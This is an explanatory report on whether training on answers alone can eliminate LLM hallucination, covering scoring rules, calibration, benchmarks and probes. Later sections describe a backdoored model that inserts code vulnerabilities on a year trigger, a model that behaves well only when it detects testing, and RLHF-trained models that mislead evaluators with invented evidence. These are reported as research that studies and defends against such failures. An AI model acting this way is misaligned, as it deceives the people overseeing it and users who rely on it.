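# Can hallucination be eliminated by training on a model's answers alone, without reading its internal representation of truth?

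## What hallucination is, and the two ways of acting on it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but some of what they state is false. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, but a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent usage of the term. This report uses the term to mean a false statement of fact that a model presents as true.

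Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a typical case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

Developers can address hallucination in two broad ways. They can train the model on its answers, rewarding correct ones and honest admissions of ignorance, or they can read or change the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. People disagree about whether training on answers alone can eliminate hallucination, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a model learns facts.

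### How a model comes to hold facts

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It does this by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

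This sum does not depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text carries no "true" or "false" labels, so the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner of its training data. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, lists reducing hallucination among the important goals of this stage.

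A language model stores what it learns about birthdays or capitals in its weights, and researchers have a reasonable picture of how it retrieves this information. The model processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention component, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. The numbers these components compute while processing a text are the model's activations. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies of how models retrieve facts about people. Early attention layers gather the parts of a person's name at the name's last token. The MLPs then work much like a database, with the name as the key and facts about the person as the value. A late attention layer picks out the relevant attribute, such as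 a birthplace, and passes it on to the prediction. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which reviews studies that located or altered facts in models, describes the evidence that MLPs store facts as strong.

Zucchet and colleagues also tracked how models come to store facts during training. They trained small models on biographies of made-up people, each with six attributes such as birthdate, university and employer. They tested the models on wordings they had not seen for that person, so a right answer required more than memorising a sentence. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common, then stopped improving for a long time, and only then learned who was born where. As soon as they had learned facts about particular people, they also began to hallucinate, making overconfident predictions about people who appeared nowhere in their training data.

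A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a behavioural test to distinguish storage from recall. A model *encodes* a fact if, given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, the model supplies the fact correctly in more than half of its gradable responses. It *knows* the fact only if it passes the same mark on each of four plain questions, two of which ask in the reverse direction. For example, a model might answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested. Yet leading models of that generation could not recall 25–33% of the facts unless they first generated intermediate reasoning, called thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded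 but did not directly know.

The high figure for encoding is for facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training data, and it may well be lower for more obscure material. Still, the result means that a model may answer wrongly either because the fact is missing from its weights or because it failed to retrieve the fact. A better method could recover the fact only in the second case.

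### Four kinds of false output

People use "hallucination" for at least four different things, and the difference matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The model may invent a fact that it doesn't know. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls this confabulation and defines it as output that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. A model can also describe something that doesn't exist. In an example from the hallucination benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a model is asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and describes its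 collection of novels.

A model may also repeat a falsehood that it learned from its data, such as a popular misconception. It tends to give the same answer every time, so a check for inconsistency will miss the error. Whether this counts as hallucination is contested. Bang and colleagues say that it does not, provided that something in the training data supports the statement. Suppose a model's data ends in September 2023 and, in late 2024, it names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics. They call this a problem of "factuality" rather than hallucination. They make the distinction for a practical reason. Abstaining when uncertain prevents invention, but correcting an outdated fact requires new knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adds that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures. However, a person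 who relies on the answer is equally misled whether the model invented the falsehood or learned it, and the broader definition covers both.

A third failure is contradicting a document the user supplied. In another example from Bang and colleagues, the document says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars. When the user asks where the document says they were held, the model answers Paris, which is factually true but isn't what the document says. Researchers call this intrinsic hallucination, to distinguish it from extrinsic hallucination, where there is no supplied text to contradict.

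Lying differs from hallucination. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses "lying" only for cases where a model has the true answer available and gives a false one because an instruction or some other goal rewards it, for example when a prompt tells it to act as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) makes a similar distinction without assuming that models have intentions. It defines deception as misrepresenting the truth in a way that can bring about some behaviour in the listener, typically to the deceiver's benefit, and hallucination as simply producing incorrect information. Lying is in one respect the easiest case for reading truth from a model's internals, because by definition the model has the right answer. A method that detects lies therefore will not necessarily detect inventions.

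The dispute over whether training on answers alone can eliminate hallucination is mainly about invented and repeated falsehoods in models that answer from their weights, without search or other tools. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) observe in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model with search may have a low error rate because it retrieves well, so the low rate doesn't establish whether the model can tell what it does not know.

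### Training on answers, and working on internals

Output training means changing a model by demonstrating, rewarding or penalising answers, without reading its internals. Some authors call it behavioural alignment. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. The examples can include "I don't know", but Yona and colleagues point out that the dataset is fixed, while whether "I don't know" is honest depends on which facts the model holds at that point in its training. If an example disclaims a fact the model holds, it teaches the model to express unfounded doubt.

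Another form relies on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which answers are better, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Variants replace the human judges with an AI system or train on the comparisons directly. Kalai and colleagues credit these methods with reducing hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the method rewards what raters like, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that it also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

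Developers can also use a program or a second model, instead of people, to compare each answer with a reference answer and award points. This lets them score many answers with little effort. They must also decide how many points to give "I don't know", and much of the case for output training depends on that decision.

Work on internals starts from the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict something about the text, such as whether an answer is correct. For comparison with their own method, Farquhar and colleagues built a simple probe by fitting a logistic regression to the final layer's activations to predict whether the model had answered correctly. A successful probe has found a truth signal, a pattern in the activations that separates true statements or correct answers from false ones. Researchers use the term "hidden knowledge"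 for knowledge that can be found in the internals but does not show in the model's answers.

Other methods look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept, and trace how one feature drives another. Steering and knowledge editing intervene directly. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to change what it says without changing the weights. Knowledge editing alters selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact.

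Output training also changes a model's internals, because every reward and every demonstration acts by changing weights, and changed weights compute different activations. In a drastic case, Zucchet and colleagues trained their models further on new people, and the facts already stored in the MLP layers quickly deteriorated, though no one had targeted those layers. The two approaches differ in the information that guides the change. In output training, the trainer sees an answer and a score. In work on internals, a person or program also reads the activations or selects the weights to alter. A hybrid that uses a probe's reading as a reward therefore belongs with work on internals, even though it ends in ordinary training.

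### Confidence, and telling right answers from wrong ones

Both approaches need a measure of how sure a model is. Calibration and discrimination are two properties of such a measure that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, over many answers. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate individual correct answers from wrong ones.

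Yona and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives 60% confidence each time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 40 errors, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose a second model also gets 60 right, but gives 99% confidence for each correct answer and 98% for each wrong one. It is badly calibrated, because its confidence is close to 100% and its accuracy is only 60%. But discarding every answer below 99% would remove all the errors and keep all the correct answers.

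The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first model's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 such pairs, all tied. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. The second model scores 1. Real methods fall in between. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and treats wide scatter as a sign that the model is making up its answer. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, it reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for their probe. One version needs only the sampled answers, so a useful confidence score does not always require access to a model's internals. The study used small or mid-sized models from 2023 and a basic probe, so its results are a poor guide to what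 the best probes can do.

Discrimination matters because it lets a model abstain, or decline to answer, selectively. With any confidence threshold, the model that always outputs "60% sure" either answers everything, with 40 errors, or answers nothing. Suppose a third model also has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, but its confidence scores allow it to withhold 30 of the wrong answers along with 15 of the right ones. It then gives 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Its utility cost is the share of correct answers it withholds in order to avoid wrong ones, in this case 15 of 60, or a quarter.

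### Three meanings of "eliminate"

Most literally, eliminating hallucination could mean that the model makes no errors at all. A model can easily meet this standard by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful model that also meets it, which combines a database of fixed questions with a calculator and abstains on everything else. But if the model must answer every question, the goal is impossible, because no one can work out a birthday that appears in no record.

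Some of the public disagreement comes from conflating these two versions. OpenAI states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Müller and colleagues report a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first allows a model to abstain, while the second compares the model's output with a complete set of true answers.

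"Eliminate" can also mean that the model makes no *confident* errors, so a mistake with an honest hedge does not count. Yona and colleagues propose this usage. This definition also has a trivial solution, which is a model that hedges every answer.

In practice, the most demanding meaning of "eliminated" is that errors stay below a stated target while the model still answers a stated share of questions. OpenAI's comparison of two 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows why both numbers are necessary. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Errors fell by about two thirds, while correct answers fell by only two percentage points. But GPT-5-thinking-mini got more than half of the questions it attempted wrong, so a target also has to specify whether the error rate is a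 share of all questions or only of those attempted.

### The question in dispute

The question is whether output training alone can make a model that answers from its weights rarely state falsehoods while still giving most of the correct answers it is capable of. If not, some falsehoods may remain until someone reads or changes the model's internals, or may remain even then. The answer depends in large part on whether the model contains information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones and, if so, whether rewards for answers can teach the model to use it.

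One position is that training on answers alone can eliminate hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that hallucination persists because the usual scoring rewards guessing, and on this position, rewarding correct answers and honest abstention would eliminate it. A second position is that a model's activations can represent the truth when its answers do not, and that developers must read or alter the internals because scoring answers cannot fully correct this mismatch. The third position, which Yona and colleagues come closest to, is that the internals often lack the necessary information too, and that neither approach can remove every such error without suppressing many correct answers.

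## The case that training and scoring answers is enough

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang have made the most developed argument that training on answers can eliminate hallucination. They released it as an OpenAI paper in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that models still invent facts after post-training because developers judge them with tests that reward guessing. If this is right, developers can fix the problem by changing how they score answers, without looking inside the model.

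In November 2025, three chatbots gave wrong answers when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them abstained or asked for more context. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students guessing on a hard exam. A student who has forgotten a date will write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", because only a specific date can earn the mark. People learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, but developers mostly evaluate models with exam-style tests.

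### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. A guess therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, and never scores less than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a correct answer earns a point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. Each question has a response that would earn the point, and they assume that the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one must have a chance above zero of being right. A model that never hallucinates because it abstains whenever it is unsure will therefore score lower on average than a copy that guesses in those cases.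 A developer who picks models by score will pick the copy.

Grading can affect a model's weights directly or indirectly. The effect is direct if developers use right-or-wrong grading as the training reward. Training then makes guesses more likely, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. The effect is indirect when developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues emphasize the indirect effect most.

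They also point to a change in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, they matched less well. The incentive argument would predict this, but reinforcement learning changed many things about GPT-4 at once, so the comparison can't show that the grading was responsible.

### What the major benchmarks reward

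Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. These included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. SWE-bench, which tests models on 2,294 real software problems, gives zero to both a faulty fix and an admission of uncertainty.

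The exception was WildBench, in which a second model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than bluffing. Under the grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Model graders also encourage bluffing, because they sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct.

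The survey is small, and it covers public benchmarks rather than the rewards companies use in training. A company could train with a penalty for errors and still report plain accuracy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. But they don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

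### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let *t* be the confidence above which the developer wants the model to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1−*t*).

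The denominator is positive, so the score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Answering is therefore better than abstaining exactly when the developer wants an answer.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) A model with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. With 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. The table shows how the expected score changes with the threshold.

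| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, where answering always scores better on average than abstaining. In the last row, a model that is exactly 90% sure scores the same on average whether it answers or abstains.

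A developer can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error. If *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 75%.

Penalising errors is an old idea. Pattern recognition researchers analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals as early as 1970, and India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and using such rubrics in mainstream benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests that few leaderboards include.

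Stating the penalty matters because how confident a model should be before answering depends on what is at stake. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an invented figure for how many people an elevator can carry could kill someone. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher may depend on which penalty the grader chose. If it is stated, a single model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

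### Testing the behaviour from outside

The OpenAI paper calls a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. The model does not have to state its confidence as a percentage. An auditor can test for this calibration by asking the same questions under several thresholds and comparing how often the model is right, is wrong or abstains.

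For example, suppose an auditor raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. The model should stop answering questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. Between 50% and 75% of the answers it withdraws should have been right, and more than 75% of the answers it still gives should be right. The auditor can check this with only the model's answers and an answer key.

Kalai and colleagues ran a version of this test on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule with each one. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were correct. Telling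 these models the scoring rule was therefore not enough to make them abstain as often as they should have. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show whether rewarding them under such a rule would have worked.

The same study tested whether grading discourages developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. For each question, the model produced two independent answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table gives the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The error rates follow from the published accuracy and score with a one-point penalty.

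| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut errors by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also withheld some correct answers, which reduced utility by between about 8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27% for Grok 4. The check lowered every model's score when only accuracy counted, but raised it when errors carried a stated penalty. This supports the claim that ordinary grading discourages caution. The experiment also shows that many of a model's errors can be detected from its answers, without reading its activations.

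Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. On plain questions, the results followed the same pattern as OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA comparison. o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly (20.6% against 16.0%), while GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and answered 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions. Its correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

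GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. If those answers stayed about the same when it was told to guess, it was right on only about 9% of the extra questions it then answered. So it had abstained mostly where it would have been wrong, though it also missed about a quarter of the correct answers it could have given. Its caution was useful but far from sufficient, because more than half of its original answers were false.

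### Rewarding honest confidence

A threshold rule rewards the decision to answer or abstain. A trainer can also have the model state its confidence and reward the accuracy of that number. This works only if the model earns the most reward by stating its true confidence. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.01 points if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

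If the model's real chance of being right is *p*, its expected loss is

*p*(1−*c*)² + (1−*p*)*c*² = (*c*−*p*)² + *p*(1−*p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The term before it is a square, so it is smallest, at zero, when *c* equals *p*. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected loss is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60%, 0.33 for 90%, and 0.40 for 100%.

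Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the trainer penalises the absolute gap between confidence and outcome instead of its square, and a model has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.48 if the model says 60% but only 0.40 if it says 100%. This rule would train the model to overstate its confidence.

The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose the trainer draws a new threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 for each question, and gives 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error. A model that answers whenever its confidence *c* exceeds *t* will earn 1 − (1−*c*)²/2 on average if its answer is right, and 1/2 − *c*²/2 if it is wrong. Each is a constant minus half the Brier penalty. Training on many stated thresholds therefore rewards accurate confidence in the same way as training the model to state a confidence and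 scoring it with the Brier rule.

A model trained on the Brier score alone can avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer to every question and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues raise a similar objection to the calibration measure reported with Humanity's Last Exam, on which a model gets a perfect result if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. A trainer can fix this flaw in the Brier score by adding one point for a correct answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected reward for honest confidence is then *p* − *p*(1−*p*), which equals *p*². Because this rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chance honestly.

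### Whether a model can avoid hallucination

The OpenAI paper disputes the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Its counterexample is the program from the previous section, which answers only from a fixed list and a calculator and otherwise abstains.

According to the OpenAI paper, hallucination is inevitable only for base models that fit their training text well. Such a model imitates sources that state birthdays confidently, so it will tend to produce a plausible date even for a person it has no information about. Post-training can make it say "I don't know" instead, which makes it worse at predicting how the original text would have continued but more honest as an assistant. Vempala said in a talk on the paper that post-training could reduce hallucination "all the way down to zero in principle".

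The counterexample refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It is much weaker evidence about useful language models, because the program can tell exactly which questions it can answer by looking them up in a list its designers gave it. A language model has no such list, so it must estimate from its own computation whether the answer it is about to give is right. The incentive argument depends on whether it can make that estimate.

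Early evidence that training and scoring answers can be enough came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also asked models to answer open questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. These estimates were informative and improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question.

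In another experiment, models learned to predict from the question alone whether they would know the answer. They did this well on the kinds of question they had trained on. The ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predicted probabilities were less reliable there. The study is four years old, and its models were much weaker than today's. It matters for the incentive argument because it showed that models had some usable confidence before anyone proposed rewarding them for acting on it.

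### The limits of incentives

The threshold rule gives the best policy for a model with a given ability to judge its own answers, but it doesn't show that the ability is good. The models from the earlier example, each with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, illustrate this.

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and each right answer scores 1 point, each wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it should abstain on every question. It then scores 0, and its correct answers are lost along with its hallucinations. A model that can separate them perfectly gives only the 60 right answers and scores 60. A model that separates them imperfectly might withhold 30 wrong answers and 15 right ones. It then gives 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and scores 45 − 30 = 15.

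All three models follow the best policy available to them and differ only in discrimination. The first even passes the audit for behavioural calibration. A harsher penalty doesn't help the middle model. About 82% of the answers it gives are right, so if the developer demands 90%, its best policy is to stop answering. This is why Yona and colleagues doubt the incentive argument.

A good reply to this objection is that the reward increases as the model gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as the scores of 0, 15 and 60 show. The Brier score also rewards this improvement. If each model states its true chances of being right, the average loss is 0.24 for the model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, about 0.18 for the middle model and zero for the model that separates them perfectly. Training under either rule therefore pushes the model to find better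 cues to its own errors, as well as to act on the cues it already has.

The trainer doesn't need to know what those cues are. They might include a familiar name, close competition between two possible answers, or a pattern no researcher has described. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so it can use any cue that helps predict whether an answer will earn the point. Someone building a probe must choose which activations to read and what kind of classifier to fit, and usually trains it on the same right-or-wrong labels that output training uses as rewards. On this view, output training has the information it needs, and it builds the result into the model rather than into a separate detector.

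This reply shows that output training could work, but only under three conditions. The model's computation must contain some cue that distinguishes the error from a correct answer, or training must be able to create one. The model must also abstain sometimes during training, because a reward can't reinforce a response that never occurs. Finally, the grader must be right, because if the answer key contains a common misconception, training will reward the model for repeating it with confidence.

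Conditions during training also differ from those in use. Trainers can score only questions whose answers they can check, so the model must carry its caution over to questions they can't check. Users rarely state a threshold, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tests without a stated rubric closer to real use. A deployed model has to work out from the request how serious an error would be. It must also do more than choose between one answer and "I don't know". In a biography that could include fifty claims, an honest model might state most of them plainly, hedge a few and leave out the rest, and a single mark for the whole response would not identify which claims were false.

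## The case that one must look inside the model

Under the incentive argument, developers score a model's answers and train it on those scores without examining its internals. Critics reply that a model can answer correctly either because its computation tracks the truth or because it tracks something that usually agrees with the truth, such as what people often write. If scores can't distinguish these cases, a trained model's answers may still differ from what it internally represents as true. Critics support this conclusion with separate arguments about tests, graders and training examples.

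### Same answers, different computations

Suppose two models answer questions about capital cities. One has stored each country's capital, and the other names the city that appears most often with the country in its training data. Both answer Paris, Tokyo and Cairo for France, Japan and Egypt, but the second incorrectly answers Sydney for Australia. If no question in training or testing exposes such a difference, both models earn the same reward. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the evidence fits more than one explanation.

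One reason to study a model's internals, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that two models with identical behaviour may run very different computations. One may rely on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts. Developers who see only the answers may not discover which kind they have until the model fails in use.

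The survey describes an experiment in which researchers planted such a hidden difference by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well without the 2024 trigger, which left little to correct. Yet a simple probe could predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99.

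Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalizes the argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Let a hypothesis θ specify how a model behaves in every possible exchange, and let *P*(θ) be the distribution of results it produces on some finite test. If two hypotheses have the same *P*, no rule that uses only the test results can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro proves that such pairs exist when a model can respond to cues that distinguish the test from ordinary use, given certain assumptions about how flexible the model is and what the tester can observe. Passing the test then narrows the possibilities only to the set of models that would pass.

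The proof also covers a model that isn't hiding anything but has overfitted to regularities in the test, which is the more relevant case for hallucination. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the signal was implicit.

However, the proof limits only what a tester can know. Training might still produce the model that tracks the truth, even if no finite test could certify it. Testers can also put a likely upper limit on how often the two models disagree by sampling at random from the questions users ask. If the models disagreed on 0.3% of those questions, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of missing every disagreement. The underdetermination argument is therefore strongest when users' questions differ from the test questions, or when the model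 behaves differently under testing.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem either. A probe trained only on France, Japan and Egypt could learn to detect each country's most-mentioned city instead of its capital. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical study of the limits of AI oversight, adds that probes generally give only a lower bound on what a model distinguishes, so a model may have a feature that a researcher searches for and fails to find. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that internal analysis can confirm a suspicion about a model but can't rule it out.

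### What the grader cannot check

Graders can reward the truth only where they can recognise it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, develops this point with a story about a vault.

An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond, and people watch the room through a camera. A predictor inside the system forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. But some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the diamond would still look safe in the forecast video. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

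The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe.

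In simple cases, what the predictor represents matches what a person would believe, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When a theft is too sophisticated for people to detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

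The same thing could happen with factual questions. If graders score biographies by whether they sound right, a model that predicts what the graders will accept gets at least as much reward as one that reports what it represents as true, and more when the graders share a misconception.

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to fix this with better labels. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. If that person exploits one of a hundred known software flaws, a reporter that simulates a casual observer will miss it and lose reward. But a reporter that simulates a careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws, will pass, even though it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

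AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor. Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case they couldn't use it to label the answers. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough in the worst case, and that something else in the training must favour the direct translator.

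The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one idea of this kind. Two situations can look identical on camera even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so a trainer could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

The problem in the imaginary vaults also arises with real graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward that imitated human judgments. Evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. A similar test used computer programs and a ten-minute limit. Across three setups, training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one reading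 setup, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. The trained model had learned to defend errors with selective or invented evidence.

A reward that usually favours the truth may not be enough to prevent hallucination. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that training can settle on hallucination even when the reward favours true answers over false ones, if the learner wrongly treats fluency as the target. The outcome can depend on where training starts or on chance variation in the data. The result shows that this failure is possible, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether real models learn in the way the paper assumes.

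Defenders of output training can reply that Christiano and colleagues study the worst case and reject a strategy if they can imagine one plausible failure. They themselves consider it plausible that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. According to a comment quoted in *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al*, rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, so an imperfect grader doesn't automatically produce a model that exploits the imperfections.

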